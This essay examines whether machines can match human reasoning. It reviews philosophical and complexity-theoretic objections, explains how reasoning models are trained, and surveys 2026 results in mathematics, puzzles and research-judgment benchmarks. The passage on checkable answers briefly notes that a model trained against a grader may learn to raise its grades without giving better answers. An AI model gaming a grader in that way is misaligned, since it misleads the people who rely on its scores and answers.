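They still need a single score for each faculty, however, and they don't specify how to calculate it. Suppose a system gets full marks for deduction, induction, analogy and mathematics but zero for abduction, the ability to form explanations. Its reasoning score is 80 by the arithmetic mean and 0 by the geometric mean. More testing would not settle which score is right, because that depends on how well the other four abilities can substitute for abduction in the system's intended work. They might make up for most of the loss in checking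 proofs but would be little help in finding out why a patient is ill.

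## Whether machines can have these abilities in principle

Premise 2 is that engineers can build each of these abilities into a machine. This is a claim about what is possible, so it could be true even if the work would be expensive and take a long time. To refute it, a critic has to identify something people do that no machine could ever do. The usual argument for the premise starts from the brain, which has all of these abilities, rather than going through them one by one.

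### Copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out what he calls the emulation argument. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

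It follows that people will build AI unless something stops them, such as a war or a decision not to. Chalmers expects this within centuries, but whether AI is possible doesn't depend on the date.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and there is little biological reason to think that the brain is an exception. If people can simulate physical processes as closely as they like, they can emulate the brain. The emulation could reason as well as the original person without predicting what that person would do next. Similarly, a weather model that starts from slightly wrong measurements soon drifts away from the real weather but still produces realistic weather.

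Chalmers considers several objections, including one from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI. Dreyfus held that the mind does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers answers that the brain could still be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and that engineers could build one. Language models are networks of roughly this kind, so this part of Dreyfus's criticism doesn't apply to them.

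John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Chalmers sets this argument aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires understanding will think he is no longer talking about reasoning. But the worry about human advantage is mostly about what machines can do.

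The remaining view is that something non-physical helps to drive the brain's behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled while people know so little about the brain.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also points out that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have both, he argues, so they should be able to produce it too, and faster.

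A critic can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered about it would be living on such a planet. Evolution's success here is therefore poor evidence that the task is easy, but it is still good evidence that the task is possible, which is all premise 2 requires.

Neither argument gives a method, a date or a price. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes, and doubts only that direct programming will succeed. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating one would require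 more than a wiring diagram.

The objections below are arguments that a particular kind of machine, or a particular way of building one, must fall short. They mostly do not dispute Chalmers's premises.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. Because the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

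The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that this means no machine that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules is equivalent to a human mind. Such a machine corresponds to some formal system, so there is a G that it cannot prove, but a person, he argued, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

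The main reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. If the system captured everything a mathematician would ever assert, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and people are not in a position to know this. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

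Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person may outdo one machine, but not all machines at once. Another machine could take the first one's Gödel sentence as an axiom. Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right about the brain, it is still a mechanical system. Engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same quantum processes, though it would not be an ordinary computer.

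### Learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore reproduce it in principle. But they deny that anyone could achieve this in practice by training a system on data. They argue that the task is intractable, meaning the work grows out of control as the situations get more complicated. For example, when the problem size n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a million trillion trillion.

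They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of a situation. If people might show 2 of 100 possible behaviours, a program choosing at random would look human 2 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success also can't shrink faster than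 the inverse of some fixed power of n.

The proof that Dr Ingenia must fail uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. It starts with a source of data in which each item has a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem, she could feed it this data, treating the items as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would exist, and otherwise not. She would then have solved Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, so she has no such method.

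Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step where she feeds in the paired data. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, but Hirahara's problem allows almost any data a computer can generate efficiently, including data unlike anything people do. A method might work well on the first kind and fail on the second, in which case the contradiction disappears.

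Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable, though it is obviously easy. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with pictures labelled as brighter or darker than a certain average. The picture task is easy because the data have structure, and human behaviour also has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves.

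A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include those written steps, the learning problem may become easier. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that he has proved it tractable. His objection to the proof looks decisive, but it leaves open whether machines can learn human behaviour in practice.

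Even if the theorem were sound, it would be about whether machines can resemble people, and would show little about whether they can reason as well. Its formula counts an answer as a success only if a person might have given it, so a correct answer to a question that everyone else gets wrong would count as a failure. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to look human in loose tests and to behave differently from people in strict ones, but this may well be true even of a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

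In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses human origins to argue against the broader claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. Physical processes on Earth did create it, so if the task is intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event took place or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This is a more mathematical version of the argument from evolution, and it has the same weakness, because it cannot rule out luck. It also does not address Dr Ingenia's own problem, because evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

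### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A theorem from September 2025 looks more threatening at first. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system can have at most two of three properties, which they define as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
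- A system is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof is related to Gödel's. Let A be an AI system that checks whether computer programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that uses A to check whether the program itself always stops. If A answers that it does, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer or declines to answer, the program stops immediately.

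If A answers "it always stops", the program runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate system is never wrong, so A never gives that answer, and the program therefore stops. People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that the program stops, but A can never give that answer. They have solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not a human-level reasoner. This version of the proof assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish.

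The people in this story have an advantage because they trust A, not because they reason better. Without that trust, they can prove only that the program stops *if* A is accurate, and a machine can prove that too. If A announced that the program stops, the announcement would make itself false.

The same thing can happen to a person. Suppose Ada never gives a wrong answer but sometimes stays silent, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Saying no would be wrong because she would then have answered no, and saying yes would be wrong because she would not have. She has to stay silent, so a friend who trusts her can work out that the correct answer is no. Ada would fail Panigrahy and Sharan's test for human-level reasoning, even though she is human and may be much cleverer than her friend.

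Much therefore rests on the demand for success on every problem that a person can provably solve. A system could match people on every problem they have ever cared about and fail the definition because of one program written to defeat it. Other parts of the definitions matter as well:

| Change to the requirements | Effect on the theorem |
|---|---|
| The system must solve nearly every problem people can solve | It no longer applies |
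| The system may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25 | A similar theorem holds, if the system always finishes |
| People don't assume that the system is accurate | They can no longer complete their proof |
| Engineers add the defeating program's answer to a new system | The new system has a defeating program of its own |

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior. Their theorem counts against the hope for a machine that is never wrong, has everyone's confidence and can settle every question. Premise 2 requires much less, because people often make mistakes and a machine that reasons as well as they do may make some too.

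### Beliefs that go beyond the data

Other critics base their case on how language models learn. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management researchers Felin and Holweg argue that AI is backward-looking because it predicts from past data, whereas people look ahead by forming theories about causes. A theory can justify a belief that existing data don't support, a mismatch they call data-belief asymmetry. People can also use the theory to choose experiments that produce new data.

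Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Someone judging by the long series of failures up to 1900 would have bet against it. The Wright brothers had ideas about lift and control, and when their gliders disappointed them in 1901, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. The new measurements helped them fly in 1903.

Felin and Holweg compare how much language a model and a child receive. They estimate that a large model in early 2024 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word, which would take a person about 164,000 years to read without a break. A child hears perhaps 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, so the model gets about 350,000 times as much language as a five-year-old. This is strong evidence that the two learn differently, but weaker evidence about what a model can do once it has learned, just as you can't tell much about how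 well someone drives from the number of lessons they needed.

*The New Associationism* (2026) is more hopeful, though it accepts the same differences: AI systems train on far more data than any person meets, use learning algorithms with no known counterpart in the brain, and fail in ways that people don't. It then asks what these systems would teach us about human learning if they proved to be useful models of it. The question is conditional, so it doesn't refute Felin and Holweg, but it shows that the gap in data doesn't settle whether the resulting abilities are alike.

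Kempt and Lavie (2026) reply more directly in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They point out that reasoning models test their intermediate steps and correct their own mistakes, which suggests that the models can do more than backward-looking prediction would allow. They concede that the models' reasoning is brittle because the models lack experience of the world. Their reply has a gap, though, because a model can find a mistake in its algebra without having any theory of cause and effect.

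The flight example offers a better defense of premise 2. The Wright brothers formed a hypothesis, built a test, measured the results and revised. None of these steps requires a brain. Felin and Holweg may be right that predicting text is a poor way to learn them, but that would be a limit on one method. Holding a belief against the evidence is also easy, and many people with bold theories of flight crashed. The rare skill is picking which of these beliefs are worth testing.

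### The jump to new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that scientific invention requires, meaning the creation of a new explanatory hypothesis. His case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

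Zahavy argues by elimination that Einstein reached his theory of gravity by jumping from experience to new axioms. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and in 1907 there was hardly any. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new axioms either, because it has to start from axioms. Einstein found them by imagining a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

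Zahavy concedes that an AI could have noticed the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism. He thinks a modern language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, could plausibly have derived the rest of general relativity. It might even have avoided an error that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to match Newton's in simple cases.

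Einstein probably had data to work from, despite the claim that he had none. In Newton's physics, an object's mass determines both how much it resists acceleration and how strongly gravity pulls on it. Nothing in the theory requires these two kinds of mass to be equal, yet experiments had found them equal to about one part in a billion. Zahavy treats this precision as a sign that Newton's theory was working well. But the equality was also an unexplained coincidence, and Einstein called the law that all bodies fall alike "uncommonly peculiar". Abduction starts from a surprising fact that needs an explanation, and this one was in physics books that a language model could read.

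Zahavy also has little evidence that imagined sensation is necessary for such a jump. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but this is one person's account of one discovery. Another mind might reach the same principle by a different route. Zahavy notes that an existing benchmark of visual puzzles already requires an abductive leap, because the solver has to work out a hidden rule from two to five examples. He finds physical simulation missing, which is a narrower complaint than a general lack of abduction.

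Kempt and Lavie even say that abduction appears to come easily to language models because of how they are trained. This conflicts less with Zahavy's paper than it seems to. A model that suggests a burst pipe to explain a wet street is choosing among explanations that people have given many times before. Zahavy asks for an explanation that nobody has given. Kempt and Lavie don't test for that, and very few people would pass such a test.

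The Riemann proof, which came ten months after Zahavy's paper, tests his argument only indirectly. Levent Alpöge and Claude had a fixed target, an accepted set of axioms and a computer to check each step. Zahavy explicitly separates proving a known conjecture from inventing a theory of the world, and he had already accepted that machines could do most of the first. The proof shows that deduction, together with whatever search for ideas it involves, can achieve much more than the examples he gave in January. If readers found a new concept in the proof that came from Claude, that would count against his wider claim that invention in every field needs an abductive jump. Experiments with models trained only on old texts, covered in the section on the Einstein test, are a more direct test.

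Whatever those experiments show, Zahavy's remedy is to give AI a "world model", a simulated environment in which it can act and see what happens. It could then, for example, cut the cable of an imaginary lift. He therefore supports premise 2 and objects only to one design. Even for that design, "structurally incapable" is too strong. Guerzhoy notes that a large enough neural network can in principle represent a model of the world, so the doubt is whether it can learn one from text. He finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments depend on what a system can learn from a feasible amount of data. That question is serious, but experiments are more likely to answer it than philosophy.

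### From each ability to all of them

Even if every objection fails and a machine could have each ability on the list, it doesn't follow that one machine could have them all. Panigrahy and Sharan prove, for example, that being accurate, having people's trust and solving whatever people can solve are each possible, but that no system can have all three properties.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers cannot build a mind piece by piece. If engineers could make all the parts and join them in a reasonable time, they could build the whole in a reasonable time, which the theorem rules out. The argument is valid but depends entirely on the theorem, so Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem undermines the conclusion too. The concern that the parts may be hard to join does not depend on the theorem.

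Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each drawing on a different ability, and a machine gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If one wrong step ruins the answer and the errors are independent, the machine solves the whole problem only about 60 per cent of the time. If it also checks each step, catches nine errors in ten, retries once whenever it catches one, and never rejects a correct step, its success rate rises to about 93 per cent, even though none of the original ten abilities has improved. A list of separate scores would not show the initial weakness or most of the value of checking.

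A defender could add coordination, the ability to use the right ability at the right time, to the list. This closes the logical gap, but premise 2 must then also hold for coordination, which may be the hardest item on the list.

The emulation argument avoids this difficulty. A copy of a whole brain would include all its abilities, even those psychologists have failed to name, and the connections between them. Every healthy adult is proof that one physical system can have the full set of human abilities. The composition problem therefore gives no reason to think a machine could not reason as well as a person, though it does mean that passing a test for each ability is not enough to show that a particular machine does.

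Inferring other abilities from one test score is safer with people than with machines, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warns that such correlations need not hold in artificial systems. A person who scores very well on a test of abstract patterns can usually also tell when a question makes no sense, but the same score from a machine is weaker evidence that it can.

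## How AI systems are trained to reason, and what they now do

An AI system's abilities depend largely on how companies train it. A reasoning model goes through three stages of training, then uses extra computation when answering hard questions. The third stage and the extra computation work best when a program can check whether an answer is right, which helps explain why the most dramatic results of 2026 came from mathematics.

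### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning, because the text includes textbooks, proofs and arguments, and being able to follow a proof helps the model predict its next line. But pretraining rewards predicting whatever the text contains, so the model can learn a common mistake as readily as the truth.

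Telling a pretrained model to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, greatly improves its performance on benchmarks such as school arithmetic problems (Leelawat and Griffin, *Watson & Holmes*, 2026). The steps help because the model reads its own words before it predicts the next one. If it has to give 47 × 86 at once, it must find the whole product in one short burst of computation. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add the two numbers.

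In the second stage, the model trains on solutions that people or stronger models have written out in steps. It learns to predict them as it would any other text, and it picks up useful habits, such as splitting a problem into cases and checking a result. However, it is still imitating, and the solutions may leave out false starts that it could learn to recover from.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software rewards success. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The software subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the model to make solutions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

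For example, if two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Trainers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Nobody has to tell the model which steps were good, because if solutions that include a check turn out right more often, training makes checking more common. But a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Developers can also reward other qualities. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, rewarded readable, well-structured reasoning as well as correct answers.

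### More computation for each answer

A trained model can spend more computation on a question by reasoning for longer, which gives it room to try another approach when the first one fails. It can also make many separate attempts. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem each time and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ

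which is about 88 per cent for 20 attempts. This is useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt.

One way to choose among a model's answers is to take the most common one. This works well if the model is right 40 per cent of the time and its errors are scattered, so that no wrong answer is as common as the right one. If the model is right 10 per cent of the time and makes the same mistake 30 per cent of the time, this method makes things worse, because the mistake will usually be the most common answer. A reliable checker avoids this problem, since it can pick out one correct proof among twenty whatever the other nineteen contain.

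### Why checkable answers matter

Mathematics and programming suit these methods because a computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, check a proof in Lean or run a program's tests in seconds. Developers can use the same check to reward the model during training and to choose among its attempts afterwards. Doctors may need years to find out whether a medical treatment worked, and lawyers may never find out whether a legal strategy was the right one, since nobody can rerun the case with a different strategy. Developers can have people or another model grade such answers, but people are slow, and a model trained against a grader may learn to get higher grades without giving better answers.

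In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford and OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity after working through it with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that other physicists still dispute the proposal. Lean could check the theory's mathematics, but not whether gravity behaves as the theory describes.

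Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be odd in a person, but it is less odd in a system that has practised on millions of problems with answers and has had little practice at planning weddings. The tests below give some evidence of how far the skill carries over to other tasks.

### Deduction: open problems in mathematics

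In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Understanding AI* calls it the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down.

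On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, covering 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to one unreleased model. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. It used about three hours' worth of computing for each solution.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases, so most of the rest needed a general argument. The paper's very rough estimate of the computing cost is $100 to $1,000 per result.

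About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. All three withdrawn papers were among the results without Lean proofs. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that the model's reasoning is most dependable when a checker can reject its mistakes.

The most important result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of the few that needed more than the standard procedure. The Riemann hypothesis concerns certain points where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in a vertical strip where one coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and Bernhard Riemann guessed that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge that gets ever thinner higher up. The model proved that none lie beyond 7/8. By symmetry, none lie below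 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

This limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number. The difference is at most roughly x to the power 7/8 under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and x to the power 1/2 under the full hypothesis. For primes below 10¹⁶, those limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Roberts that a person would have immediately won a Fields Medal for the proof.

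The October proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected that such a proof would. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It connects old ideas in a new way, much as Terence Tao had thought a proof of the full hypothesis might. This is real originality, though not the kind people usually associate with Einstein.

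Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge's starting point for the November proof of the full hypothesis was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

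Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since shortened the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

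Mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that at first glance the proof's ingredients are completely different from those of the October proof. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether the proof is a conceptual breakthrough or a very large use of existing techniques.

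On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI published separate Lean-checked proofs of another famous conjecture, Leslie Valiant's 1979 proposal that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. This means roughly that some formulas that are easy to define are very hard to compute. Both companies' systems reached the result at almost the same time, so this level of skill does not depend on one company's methods.

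AI has therefore surpassed human mathematicians on some conjectures that they had failed to prove for decades. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because it usually had no help beyond a prompt. The Riemann proof is a greater achievement, but Alpöge guided it. A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement.

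### Induction from a few examples: ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, measure whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in each pair, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, each task had been solved by at least two human testers within two attempts, and the testers averaged about 60 per cent.

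The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent on the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in the results of 4 December 2026, and that the winning entry, Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent. This is well above the average human tester's score, though below the human testers' combined result. The winning programs were contest entries, so they show that machines can do these puzzles, but not that the models people use every day are equally good at them.

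ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then reach the goal efficiently. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

The scores depend heavily on the software around the model:

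| Model | Test results from | Standard setup | With the company's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | No score reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. An adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that OpenAI's adapter is proprietary and that rival developers cannot use it. That is a good reason to prefer the standard setup for ranking companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

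Extra reasoning helped most in the standard setup, where the model's memory was poor. Astra scored 38.6 per cent there at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model solved the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, Astra scored over 98 per cent at both levels.

According to ARC Prize, Astra solved the games by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Tom Zahavy had argued that language models need a simulated world to try things out in, and Astra built a small one for itself. This is much easier than modelling gravity, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules.

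People outscored AI models on an earlier test of induction. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a solver can work out the rule behind a transformation of sequences, grids or cubes from examples. On a representative subset, the best model scored 39.8 per cent and people scored 68.5 per cent. The paper dates from May 2026, before Astra or Fable 5.2 existed, so it doesn't show whether the gap remained in December.

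Some answers marked wrong on such a test may also be reasonable. Ma and colleagues check by computer that each rule can be reversed, which guarantees one correct output for each input under that rule, but the examples may still fit more than one rule. One of their rules moves the item at position i to position i × k, wrapping round at the end, where k is the smallest number above 1 that shares no factor with the sequence's length. For a sequence of 14 items, k is 3. A solver who saw only examples of that length could sensibly conclude that k is always 3, but the intended rule uses 2 for a sequence of seven.

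### Abduction: detective cases

Leelawat and Griffin adapted a detective board game to test reasoning in ordinary language. The solver receives the evidence a little at a time and answers open questions in its own words. An automated grader, which they validated against human assessors, marks the answers. Solving a case draws on deduction, induction and abduction, because the solver has to work out who might have done it and why, then test that idea against the clues.

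Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5 per cent. About half of the rise was steady progress from one release to the next, and the rest was a jump that came with reasoning models. This is some evidence that training on checkable problems improves reasoning on other kinds of problems, though the new models may also have differed in other ways.

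Reasoning models had a particular advantage at induction early in a case, when there was little evidence. Models did worse on longer cases, even though the longest was only about 4,000 words. Newer models may have overcome this weakness. Detective cases also resemble many published stories, so a high score is little evidence that a model can produce the wholly new explanations Zahavy has in mind.

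### Insight and self-checking: Japanese riddles

Some problems require the solver to suddenly see the question differently. A traditional Japanese riddle asks which *pan* nobody can eat. *Pan* means bread, so people first think of kinds of bread, but the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. For *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues collected 201 children's riddles and tested 120 of them on 126 people, who answered 20 each. They then gave the riddles to 38 models from 2023 to 2025, without letting the models look anything up.

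People averaged 52.9 per cent, reasoning models 17.6 per cent and other models 7.6 per cent. Most models of 2025 therefore scored far below people, but GPT-5, the newest and best model in the study, roughly matched the human average, scoring within the researchers' range of 46.6 to 59.2 per cent for that average. Newer models tended to score higher, so the study gives no reason to think that the models of December 2026 score below people.

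The most common human scores were 0 and 20 out of 20, so many people seem either to see how these riddles work or to miss it completely. GPT-5 matched the human average, but relatively few people scored near that average, and GPT-5 scored well below those who solved every riddle.

Mizumoto and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found cases in which the right answer appeared but the model gave a different one. They call this "verification failure" and treat it as a weakness in metacognition. It accounted for 5 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers and 39 per cent of Grok 4's. If Grok 4 had given the right answer each time it appeared in its reasoning, its score on the full set would have risen from 37 to 62 per cent.

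That overstates what better checking could achieve. The researchers counted a failure whenever the right words appeared anywhere in the reasoning before a wrong final answer. A model that makes dozens of guesses will sometimes write the right one by luck, without any insight that would let it recognise the answer. Even so, the finding illustrates that thinking of an answer and knowing that it is right are separate abilities, and that a model may be much better at one of them.

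### Research judgment: TasteVal and TASTE

Researchers often call good judgment about research "taste", which includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested experiment design and interpretation on eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. They kept the details of the tasks secret so that no model could learn them in advance.

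Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work to separate judgment from programming skill. The person or model being tested describes an experiment, and a fixed AI programmer carries it out and reports the results, without knowing whether a person or a model made the request. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read about the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

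The main measure compares how quickly each side reaches the same score:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs

If an expert reaches a score in 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. That estimate is based on only eight tasks, so its uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. Claude Fable 5.1 completed seven tasks and had an estimated multiplier of 1.68, but its range included 1, so it is unclear whether it beat the experts.

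Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months. Models are therefore getting better at finding good results with few experiments much faster than they are improving the results themselves. The time limit on experiments doesn't count the model's thinking between them, so a model can make up for weaker intuition with a great deal of reasoning.

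TasteVal sets the problem for the researcher, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. These conditions suit reasoning models best. TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, provides no such feedback. A model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one in each pair, and its score is how often it agrees with experts.

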